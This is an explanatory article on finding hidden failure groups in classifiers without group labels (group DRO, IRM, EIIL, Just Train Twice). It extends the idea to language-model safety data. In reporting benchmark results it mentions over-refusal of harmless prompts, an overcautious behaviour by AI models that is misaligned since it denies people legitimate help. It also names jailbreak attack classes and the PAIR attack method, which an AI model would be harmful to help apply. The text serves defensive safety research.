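# Finding hidden failure groups without labels, from image classifiers to language model safety

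## Groups, environments and safety training data

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A model can get 97% of test examples right and still fail on 40% of a small subset, because a small subset hardly affects the average. Researchers call such a subset a group. Established training methods can improve a model's accuracy on a group when someone has labeled which training examples belong to it. Without those labels, the failure may go unnoticed until the model is in use. Since about 2020, some researchers have tried to find such groups by computation, mostly by using a first model's mistakes in place of the missing group labels.

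Researchers developed these methods on classifiers of images and short texts. A similar problem arises with chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests by working from lists of known harms and known tricks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and jailbreaks that share a technique form an attack class. An attack class missing from the lists is somewhat like an unlabelled group, but it is much less clear whether the two are similar enough for the same methods to work on both.

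### Average accuracy and the worst group

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label $y$, such as the kind of bird in it. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

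The loss $\ell$ grows as a prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally in the sum, so using any feature that predicts the label on most examples lowers the loss, even if it leads to wrong predictions on a few. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label everywhere.

The standard illustration is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is either "waterbird" (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The background is therefore a spurious feature that predicts the label well in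 training. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 belong to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

A standard image network trained by ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so a group with 1.2% of the weight can drop to 60% while lowering the average by less than half a point. A similar gap appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

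Worst-group accuracy, then, is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the corresponding error as

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \,\big|\, g\big]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of groups fixed beforehand, $f_\theta$ is the model, and the bracket equals one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. In most of this work a group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, as with "waterbird" and "land".

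If worst-group error is what matters, one can train against it. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of high-loss groups during training, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group.

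Group DRO's objective did little on its own. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, which brings the loss near zero in all groups and leaves group DRO nothing to improve. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Group DRO helped only when the researchers prevented this perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. With the penalty, it reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 86.7% on the worst CelebA group. ERM with the same penalty reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, since it preserved average accuracy by doing worse on the rare groups.

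### Environments and invariant features

A second tradition starts from environments, parts of the training data in which some correlations differ from those in other parts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can learn to classify landscapes and then fail on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. An algorithm can use that difference to identify which link to rely on.

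A numerical example shows exactly what "invariant" means. Let $X_1$ be random with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Then $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. A least-squares fit that predicts $Y$ from both features gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A fit on $X_1$ alone gives it the weight 1 in every environment. This fit predicts less well on the training data, but it still works if the way $X_2$ is generated later changes.

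Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this into a training rule. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the rule is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

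The goal is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that examples with the same features must have the same expected label in every environment.

The constraint contains an optimization problem for each environment, which makes it impractical to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a version called IRMv1, which swaps the constraint for a penalty:

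$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is only a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If scaling would reduce the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to predictive accuracy.

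They test the penalty on Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which each digit is red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of labels are flipped, so a model that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% at test. When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time. ERM will therefore favour colour, but the colour-only model's accuracy drops to 10% at test.

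A predictor that uses only colour and gives each answer 85% confidence has a positive penalty in both environments. It is overconfident in the first, where scaling its predictions down would lower the loss, and underconfident in the second, where scaling them up would lower it. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so the penalty is zero in both if it gives each answer 75% confidence.

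IRM's guarantees are limited. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that the proof that IRM finds an invariant predictor assumes linear data and many environments. They also note that on some nonlinear data the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, and not all of them are invariant. They cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM.

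Creager and colleagues use "environment" and "group" interchangeably, as many papers do, but the choice of partition can change which feature a model learns to rely on. Suppose group DRO treats the two training environments of Colored MNIST as the groups. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in its worse environment, and shape does so 75% of the time, so minimizing the worst loss still leads to a model that relies on colour. If the groups are instead the four combinations of colour and label, predicting from colour is wrong on every image in two of them, so relying on shape gives a much lower worst-group loss. The objective and images are the same in both cases, and only the knowledge used to choose the partition differs.

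Both methods need that knowledge for every training example, and it is often missing. Labelling can be expensive. Liu and colleagues point out that training a toxic comment classifier this way would require annotators to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Privacy rules can also forbid collecting the attribute. In other cases there may be plenty of metadata, such as the hospital or scanner that produced a medical image, but no obvious way to tell which of it matters. A rough partition can still be useful, although someone has to think of an attribute related to the one that matters. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with the related attribute "wearing lipstick", and added four irrelevant attributes for a total of 64 groups, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%.

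### How safety data come from lists

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more deliberately designed dataset. Such datasets generally start from a list of harm categories, such as fraud, weapons and hate speech, and a list of attack classes, such as role-play or requests hidden in a code. People or other models write prompts for the entries, along with the responses the developer wants, and training makes those responses more likely.

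*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) openly documents the steps. The team began with hateful statements from two existing collections, up to 2,000 for each targeted community in each language. They defined 21 types of fictional or professional setting and four classes of attack: assigning the model a persona, changing the form of the text (another language, a data format), breaking the request into steps, and presenting it as an exercise in logic. A large language model combined these with the statements to produce 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, aimed at 16 communities. The team ran the prompts on 14 models and had three judge models vote on whether each response was harmful. To fine-tune a small model, they paired its own harmful responses with refusals from a stronger model and trained it to prefer the refusals.

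Every prompt in such a collection has tags for its target, setting and technique. These tags are group labels, so one could use them directly in group DRO. But they cover only the four listed techniques, and a prompt that uses a fifth has no technique label.

In safety training data, the input is a prompt and the label is whether the model should refuse it. If harmful prompts in the data tend to share some wording or format, that pattern can mislead the model as the water background does in Waterbirds. The model then does worse on two groups. It answers harmful prompts that lack the pattern, and it refuses harmless prompts that have it, a failure known as over-refusal. How much a particular model's refusals depend on such patterns has to be tested empirically.

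### How unevenly safety holds

The broadest recent figures come from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 46 tests on 121 language models. For each model and test, it calculated the difference between the best and worst scores across categories such as attack types or topics, then averaged these differences. The average gap was 16.8 points out of 100 for safety alignment, which mostly means refusing plainly harmful requests. It was 47.0 for resistance to jailbreaks, the largest gap among the nine areas measured, and 41.1 for over-refusal, the second largest.

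Individual models' scores also vary widely from one safety test to another. GPT-4o withstood 84% of a set of hand-designed jailbreaks but only 5% of those from PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the attack until it works. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B withstood about 99% of attacks in all three jailbreak tests, including PAIR. On safety alignment, it scored above 98 in seven of nine tests but 42 and 31 in the other two, which use different definitions of harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety alignment score, 99.3, but on one test of harmless prompts that look sensitive, it gave an acceptable answer to only 20%.

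Several model names in the study refer to smaller versions ("GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" is Haiku), and the team last tested the proprietary models in late 2025, so the scores don't describe the best models of that time or of today. Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, with refusals improving on the scenarios that the data cover but not on others. The gaps are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because a best-to-worst gap also tends to grow with the number of categories in a test, and some attacks may be harder to resist than others no matter how balanced the training data are.

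*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. It measures how much computation an attacker needs to break a model. For a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, this varied about fivefold across harm categories, with harassment and bullying at one end and cybercrime at the other. The paper attributes the spread to the make-up of safety data, citing an earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that some harm categories get more than three times the coverage of others. This too is an inference, because nobody retrained the model on balanced data to see whether the spread would shrink.

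Brito and colleagues rule out more of the alternatives by applying the same attack classes and settings to every community. The defence rate, the share of attacks that fail, still varied by up to 42% within a single model depending on whom the prompt targeted. These differences persisted in larger models. The overall defence rate rose from 2% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 to 16% in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the larger version's rate was 31% for prompts about Black people and only 7% for prompts about people with mental disabilities and 8% for those about people with physical disabilities. Existing benchmarks would not show these differences because they put all of these prompts in one category, such as "identity hate".

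Category headings can also hide differences by averaging over too much. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark from September, the mean share of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts ranged only from 18.3% to 23.6% across seven risk categories, each of which mixes several attack methods. The category "Other" had the highest rate, by a narrow margin. The category for illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses but the highest rate of seriously actionable ones, 13.3%, so which group is worst depends on what is counted.

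### Unlabelled, rare and absent groups

These figures cover only categories that someone had already written down. For other categories, the contents of the training data matter a great deal, and three situations are easy to confuse.

A group may be present in the data but unlabelled. The Waterbirds dataset would be an example if the record of each image's background were deleted. The safety equivalent would be a large pool of jailbreak prompts gathered from users, with no record of the technique each one uses. The data may still contain the information needed to sort the examples into groups. Researchers designed most group-finding methods for this situation.

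Even when a group is present in the training data, finding it may not be enough if it is very rare. The ERM model on Waterbirds classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60% accuracy on its worst group at test. It had memorized the rare images without learning much from them. Memorizing also removes the mistakes that a group-finding method would look for. Even under group DRO with a strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant chosen by trial, so that training puts more emphasis on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Simply weighting rare examples more heavily is less dependable.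 On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one follows from the other, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

Lastly, a group may be absent from the training data. Group DRO takes the maximum loss only over groups that have training examples, and regrouping those examples cannot add a kind that is missing. Colored MNIST can be a misleading example because its test environment is new but contains the same combinations of colour and label as the training data, where colour disagrees with the label in about 15% of images. IRM copes with new proportions of familiar combinations, but a new attack class may contain something that no training prompt contains. Any protection then has to carry over from what the model learned about other attacks.

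Safety training sometimes carries over to groups and attack types left out of the fine-tuning data. Brito and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model of about one billion parameters on their refusal data, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans, and its defence rate on those prompts rose from 0.32 to 0.73. When they left out the attacks framed as exercises in logic, the model's weakest point, the rate on those rose from 0.06 to 0.39, though about three in five still succeeded. The held-out attacks were also more like the training prompts than a truly new class would be, since they came from the same generator and used the same kinds of hateful statement and the same settings. The experiment included no harmless prompts, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to refuse more prompts of every kind.

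## Inferring environments from a biased model: EIIL

A model trained in the standard way may reveal where an unlabelled group is in its training data. On Colored MNIST, such a model relies on colour and mostly ignores the digit, so the images it gets wrong are largely those whose colour disagrees with their label. Building good environments by hand would require knowing exactly which images those are. Creager and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a general method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), and gave a mathematical account of what makes one split of the data better than another.

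### Searching for the worst split

IRM takes the environments as given and adjusts the model until the penalty is small. EIIL first holds a biased model fixed and moves the training examples between environments until the same penalty is as large as possible. The resulting split should expose what the biased model relies on, so that training a second model on the split discourages it from relying on the same thing.

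The procedure starts from a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually one trained by ERM on the same data. The next step is to infer the environments. Each training example $i$ has a number $q_i(1)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1, and $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i(1)$ is the probability that it belongs to environment 2. The loss in environment $e$ is then a weighted sum over all $N$ examples:

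$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

The algorithm looks for the assignments that maximize the gradient penalty of the fixed reference model:

$$\max_q \; \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi,\, q) \big\|$$

This is the IRMv1 penalty with two changes. It replaces the given environment labels with probabilities, which the algorithm can adjust by gradient steps, and it omits the average loss because accuracy doesn't matter at this stage. On Colored MNIST, the search starts from random values and runs for 10,000 steps. The algorithm then samples an environment for each example, using $q_i$ as the probability. Since the reference model never changes, the search needs only its output on each example, computed once.

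The last step trains a new model from scratch with a method that requires environment labels, using the inferred environments as those labels. Creager and colleagues used IRM for two of their main datasets and group DRO for the other two. The earlier steps add little time when the final model is large. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took 4.74 hours, compared with 4.72 for group DRO alone.

### Proposition 1

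The search aims to break the condition behind IRM, that examples with the same features have the same expected label in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h$$

Proposition 1 in the EIIL paper describes a split into environments that violates the invariance principle as much as possible. Suppose the label $y$ and a spurious feature $z$ each take the value 0 or 1, and the reference model's output depends only on $z$. Then the violation is largest when one environment contains the examples where $y = z$ and the other contains those where $y \neq z$.

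The proof is short. Among examples with $z = 1$, every label is 1 in the "agree" environment and 0 in the "disagree" environment, and among examples with $z = 0$, the labels are reversed. The expected label therefore differs by 1 between the environments for every example, which is the largest possible difference. In the reverse direction, the proposition shows that if two environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, a model that uses only $z$ violates the condition the most.

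By this measure, the environments that come with Colored MNIST are weak. Colour is only slightly more reliable in one than in the other, so the expected label for a given colour differs by just 0.1 between them. After the split in Proposition 1, colour always predicts the correct label in one environment and the wrong label in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, because the random label flips are unrelated to whether colour matches the label. The split therefore gives an invariant learner a very clear signal to drop colour and keep shape.

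The proposition assumes a reference model that uses only the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues say that a model using a mixture of features may still give useful environments, but without the guarantee. The proposition also doesn't establish that its split is the only one to reach the maximum.

### Binning, and a worked example

For large datasets, Creager and colleagues offer a faster alternative to the gradient search. It groups examples with similar reference model outputs into bins. Within each bin, it puts the examples with label 1 in one environment and those with label 0 in the other. The expected label in that bin is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, which is the largest possible difference.

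The criterion sums the squares of this difference over all bins, so swapping the two environments within a single bin leaves the score unchanged. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that several optima exist. A small calculation shows that they are not equally useful.

A classifier on Colored MNIST that uses only colour predicts label 1 for red images and label 0 for green ones, with 85% confidence in each case, and is right 85% of the time. Its outputs fall into two bins, red and green, so two splits reach the maximum, not counting swaps of the environments' names. The first puts all the correct predictions in one environment and all the wrong ones in the other. The second separates the images by label, regardless of colour.

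The gradient penalty tells these two splits apart. A confidence of 85% corresponds to an output (a log-odds score) of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. With the usual logistic loss, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the multiplier $w$, taken at $w = 1$, is

$$-1.73 \times 0.15 \approx -0.26 \;\text{ if the prediction is right}, \qquad +1.73 \times 0.85 \approx +1.47 \;\text{ if it is wrong.}$$

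Right predictions make up 85% of the data and contribute $0.85 \times (-0.26) \approx -0.22$. Wrong ones make up 15% and contribute $0.15 \times 1.47 \approx +0.22$. The two cancel in the pooled data because the model is calibrated, so scaling all its predictions up or down would not reduce the loss. Putting right and wrong predictions in separate environments prevents this. A split by label puts the same mixture of 85% right and 15% wrong in both environments, so the contributions still cancel in each.

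| Split of the images | Difference in expected label for a given colour | Gradient in each environment | Sum of gradient sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments supplied with the dataset | 0.1 | +0.04 and −0.04 | 0.09 |
| By label | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| By right and wrong predictions | 1 | −0.22 and +0.22 | 0.44 |

The same pattern holds for any model with two classes and logistic loss. The derivative is negative for every correct prediction and positive for every wrong one, so the assignment that maximizes EIIL's objective always separates the reference model's mistakes from its correct predictions. Finding these mistakes, called the error set, does not require a gradient search.

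If the second model trains on the split by label instead, a colour-only predictor incurs no penalty in either environment, and IRM gives the same result as ERM. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) encountered this case in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*. Their method, EDNIL, infers environments with a network that has several output layers, and one term in its loss keeps the environments from following the labels. When they removed that term, the environments followed the labels, and accuracy on the hardest test set of a census task fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, compared with 40.7% for ERM.

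Creager and colleagues offer a proof that splitting by label within bins also maximizes the gradient penalty, but they measure the penalty separately in each bin and so miss the cancellation between bins. Their experiments on Colored MNIST avoided the problem because the reference model was so confident that only two bins contained any examples. Splitting by label within those bins amounted to separating errors from correct predictions.

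### Fairness without demographic labels

The idea of searching for the worst possible groups comes from research on fairness, where the groups are usually demographic and developers often cannot record who belongs to them. In the United States, for example, creditors must treat applicants fairly but generally may not ask for their race, religion or sex.

An early answer was multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is calibrated on a group if, among the members to whom it gives a probability of, say, 30%, the outcome occurs about 30% of the time. This is a weak protection. A lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average repayment rate and be perfectly calibrated there, while turning away every resident who would have repaid. Multicalibration therefore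 requires calibration on every subset $S$ in a large family $\mathcal{C}$. Roughly, for each $S$ and each predicted value $v$,

$$\big|\, v - \mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\,] \,\big| \le \alpha$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $p^*_i$ is the true probability and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The family might contain every sufficiently large subset that a small decision tree can pick out from the data. It has to have some such limit, because accuracy on every conceivable subset would amount to perfect prediction. But nobody has to name the subsets in advance, and they need not correspond to any demographic category. The drawback is that the running time of the learning algorithm grows in proportion to the number of subsets in the family.

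IRM's condition is closely related to calibration. When a model outputs a single score, the condition requires examples with the same score to have the same expected label in every environment, so the model's calibration curve must be the same in all of them. EIIL looks for the two environments where the reference model's calibration curves differ most, then trains a new model to make its curves more similar across them.

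The closest relative of EIIL is adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), from Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. It trains two models against each other:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_i \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

In ARL, the learner $h_\theta$ minimizes a weighted loss, while an adversary computes the weights $\lambda_\phi$ from each input and label to make that loss as large as possible. Earlier work had emphasized the examples with the largest losses, which can lead a model to concentrate on outliers and mislabelled examples. Because ARL's weights have to be a function of the input and label, a simple enough adversary can emphasize a region of the data but not scattered individual errors. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the paper, but ARL's performance still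 declined when the labels were noisy.

EIIL has no comparable restriction. Each training example has its own free $q_i$, so mislabelled examples can end up in the same environment as a rare group. The assignments also don't provide a rule for sorting new examples or a description of what the examples in an environment have in common.

### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on two image datasets, a set of online comments and a set of census records. The last column below shows the accuracy of a model that had environment or group labels.

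| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better without environment labels than IRM did with them. That fits the calculation above, although the 2.9-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs. A model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, and one trained on greyscale images reached 72.6%. The binning shortcut scored 69.0%, so the gradient search did not improve accuracy here.

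Other methods that work without environment labels failed on this dataset. ARL reached 20.7% test accuracy, and GEORGE, which clusters the examples within each class and treats the clusters as groups, reached 12.8%. Learning from Failure, which trains a biased and a debiased model side by side, reached 90.0% with its default setting. That is higher than any model could achieve from the digits alone, and its training accuracy was only 15.0%. It had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, which works when the test set reverses the correlation. A high score on a reversed test set is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the right feature.

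Waterbirds is the better test of finding a hidden group because its images are more complex and ERM does not fail outright. EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO trained with true group labels, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. EIIL placed most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in the same inferred environment.

The CivilComments result is much weaker evidence than it looks. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. With 269,038 training comments, Creager and colleagues used the shortcut of separating the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. They tried several settings for the reference model and kept the one that led to the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. According to an appendix, the chosen model was a constant classifier, which gives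 every comment the same answer. Its errors are all the comments of one class, so the inferred environments were just the two labels. This split would have been useless to IRM, but group DRO compares losses and can benefit from giving more weight to the class it does worse on. The 5.4-point improvement therefore came from balancing the classes, not from anything EIIL discovered about identities.

Adult-Confounded is a resampled version of a standard census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the training set, 94% of men and 6% of women have the high-income label, and in the test set these proportions are reversed. ARL scored 61.3%, a little under two thirds of the way from ERM's score to EIIL's.

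A further experiment on the same data tested the two parts of the method separately. Accuracy was 69.2% with the inferred environments but no gradient penalty, compared with 79.8% for the full method in that set of runs. Random environments with the penalty gave 17.6%. IRM averages the loss within each environment and then adds the averages, so each example in the smaller environment counts for more even without the penalty. If the smaller environment mostly holds the reference model's mistakes, as the calculation above suggests, their extra weight accounts for most of the improvement over ERM.

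All these figures are optimistic, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge. For Adult-Confounded, they chose each method's settings by evaluating 20 candidates on the test set. For Waterbirds, they reused settings that earlier researchers had selected on a validation set with more balanced groups than the training data. Someone looking for an unknown group would have neither set available for choosing settings.

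### Dependence on the reference model

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature, which in Colored MNIST is colour. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in that dataset. Colour always agrees with the label 85% of the time, while the digit's shape predicts the label correctly whenever the label has not been flipped. ERM therefore learns to use colour when more than about 15% of the labels are flipped, and shape when fewer are.

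With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the given environments. Between 10% and 20%, its accuracy fell between those of ERM and IRM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned to use shape and its mistakes were the images with flipped labels. Splitting on those mistakes produces one environment where shape always agrees with the label and another where it never does, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. Colour then looks like the invariant feature, so the second model learns to use it. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

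EIIL does not identify which feature is spurious. It steers the second model away from whatever the reference model uses, and would do the same if colour were the feature worth keeping. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Creager (*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*) says that EIIL offers no "free lunch". It replaces the assumption that someone can supply environment labels with the assumption that someone can supply a model that is not robust to the relevant shift.

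For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for a single pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results. They suspect that a network learns easy features such as the background first, which makes an early model more biased. The formula suggests that longer training also hurts because a network that has memorized its training images has no error set, and its high confidence brings all the derivatives close to zero.

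In practice it is hard to know when to stop training the reference model. Huang and colleagues reran EIIL with settings chosen only on held-out data that resembled the training data. It still greatly improved accuracy on their versions of Colored MNIST (63.1%, against 21.7% for ERM) and Adult-Confounded (70.2% against 40.7%). On Waterbirds, though, its worst-group accuracy was 68.6%, below ERM's 72.8%, and varied widely between runs. It also scored slightly below ERM on the hardest part of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the wording of one sentence often gives away the answer. These researchers were promoting a rival method and used a smaller image network, so their results are not a direct check on the original ones. On Waterbirds, they also found that a reference model trained for 500 steps led to a validation accuracy of 95.8%, against 94.7% for one trained for 100 steps. Selecting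 by validation accuracy therefore favoured the longer-trained model, even though the shorter-trained one gave much better results on the worst group.

Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model using validation data that contain the expected kind of shift, and preferring a model whose accuracy drops sharply on those data. A developer could do this for jailbreaks by holding back some known attack classes. But the developer can't hold back an attack class that nobody has listed, and would have to hope that a reference model chosen using known attacks also fails on unknown ones.

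### More than one spurious feature

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each have a single spurious feature with two values. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) studied the case of two such features, one stronger than the other. A reference model that uses both will follow the stronger one whenever they conflict. It therefore makes its mistakes on examples where the stronger feature disagrees with the label, and EIIL splits the data only by whether that feature agrees with the label. If the two features are independent among examples with the same label, the weaker one predicts the label equally well in both environments, so it passes the test for an invariant feature and the second model keeps using it.

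A version of MNIST built to test this has both a colour and a small patch that correlate with the label. With settings chosen on data like the training data, EIIL with IRM scored 50.6% on the test set, the same as ERM. A classifier using only shape could score at most 75%. Even with settings chosen on the test data and the exact split into majority and minority supplied, accuracy reached only 63.9%, which suggests that the split itself was at fault and not just errors in the reference model.

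Chen and colleagues found a second problem on real text. When EIIL split MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one environment and 0.17 in the other. This is partway to the useless split by label. They prove that when the label proportions differ between inferred environments, a model that satisfies IRM's condition cannot be free of the spurious feature.

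Their alternative, SCILL, uses the reference model's output to divide the examples into more than two groups, and keeps dividing until the output no longer predicts the label within a group. It then reweights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. With IRM and settings chosen on data like the training data, SCILL raised accuracy on the modified MNIST from 50.6% to 62.5%. On HANS, a test set designed so that word overlap between two sentences is no longer a reliable clue, SCILL reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM.

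Refusal data could easily contain several misleading patterns at once, such as a typical phrase, a format and a prompt length, and one round of EIIL might expose only the strongest. One remedy is to repeat the procedure, using each new model to look for patterns the last split missed. Creager tried a simple version of this early on and found it unstable, but reports that Mishra and Liu later got an iterated version to work.

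## Upweighting a first model's mistakes: Just Train Twice

On two-class problems, EIIL's search ends by separating a first model's mistakes from its correct predictions. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues presented at the same conference in 2021, uses neither the search nor environments. It trains a model, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times.

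### The algorithm

The first model trains by ERM for $T$ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Its mistakes form the error set:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{first}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

A second model then starts again from the beginning and minimizes

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

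In practice, each example in the error set appears $\lambda$ times per epoch and all other examples appear once. With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary ERM. Only the list of mistakes carries over from the first model, and it stays fixed while the second model trains. Because the method needs only this list, developers can also try it on a chat model, using the prompts the model fails on as the error set.

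Liu and colleagues trained the first model for 60 epochs on Waterbirds and upweighted the training examples it misclassified by a factor of 100. They used one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 on the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. They chose these values by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT lost its advantage over ERM on both image datasets.

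### Stopping the first model early

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a short argument for why a biased model's mistakes point to rare groups. Suppose the model follows the spurious feature except with a small probability $\epsilon$. It is then wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the majority, where the feature agrees with the label, and on a share $1-\epsilon$ of the minority, where it doesn't. If the minority makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, Bayes' theorem gives

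$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{\pi(1-\epsilon)}{\pi(1-\epsilon) + (1-\pi)\,\epsilon}$$

On Waterbirds, $\pi$ is 5%. Minority images would make up 84% of the mistakes if $\epsilon = 1\%$ and half of them if $\epsilon = 5\%$.

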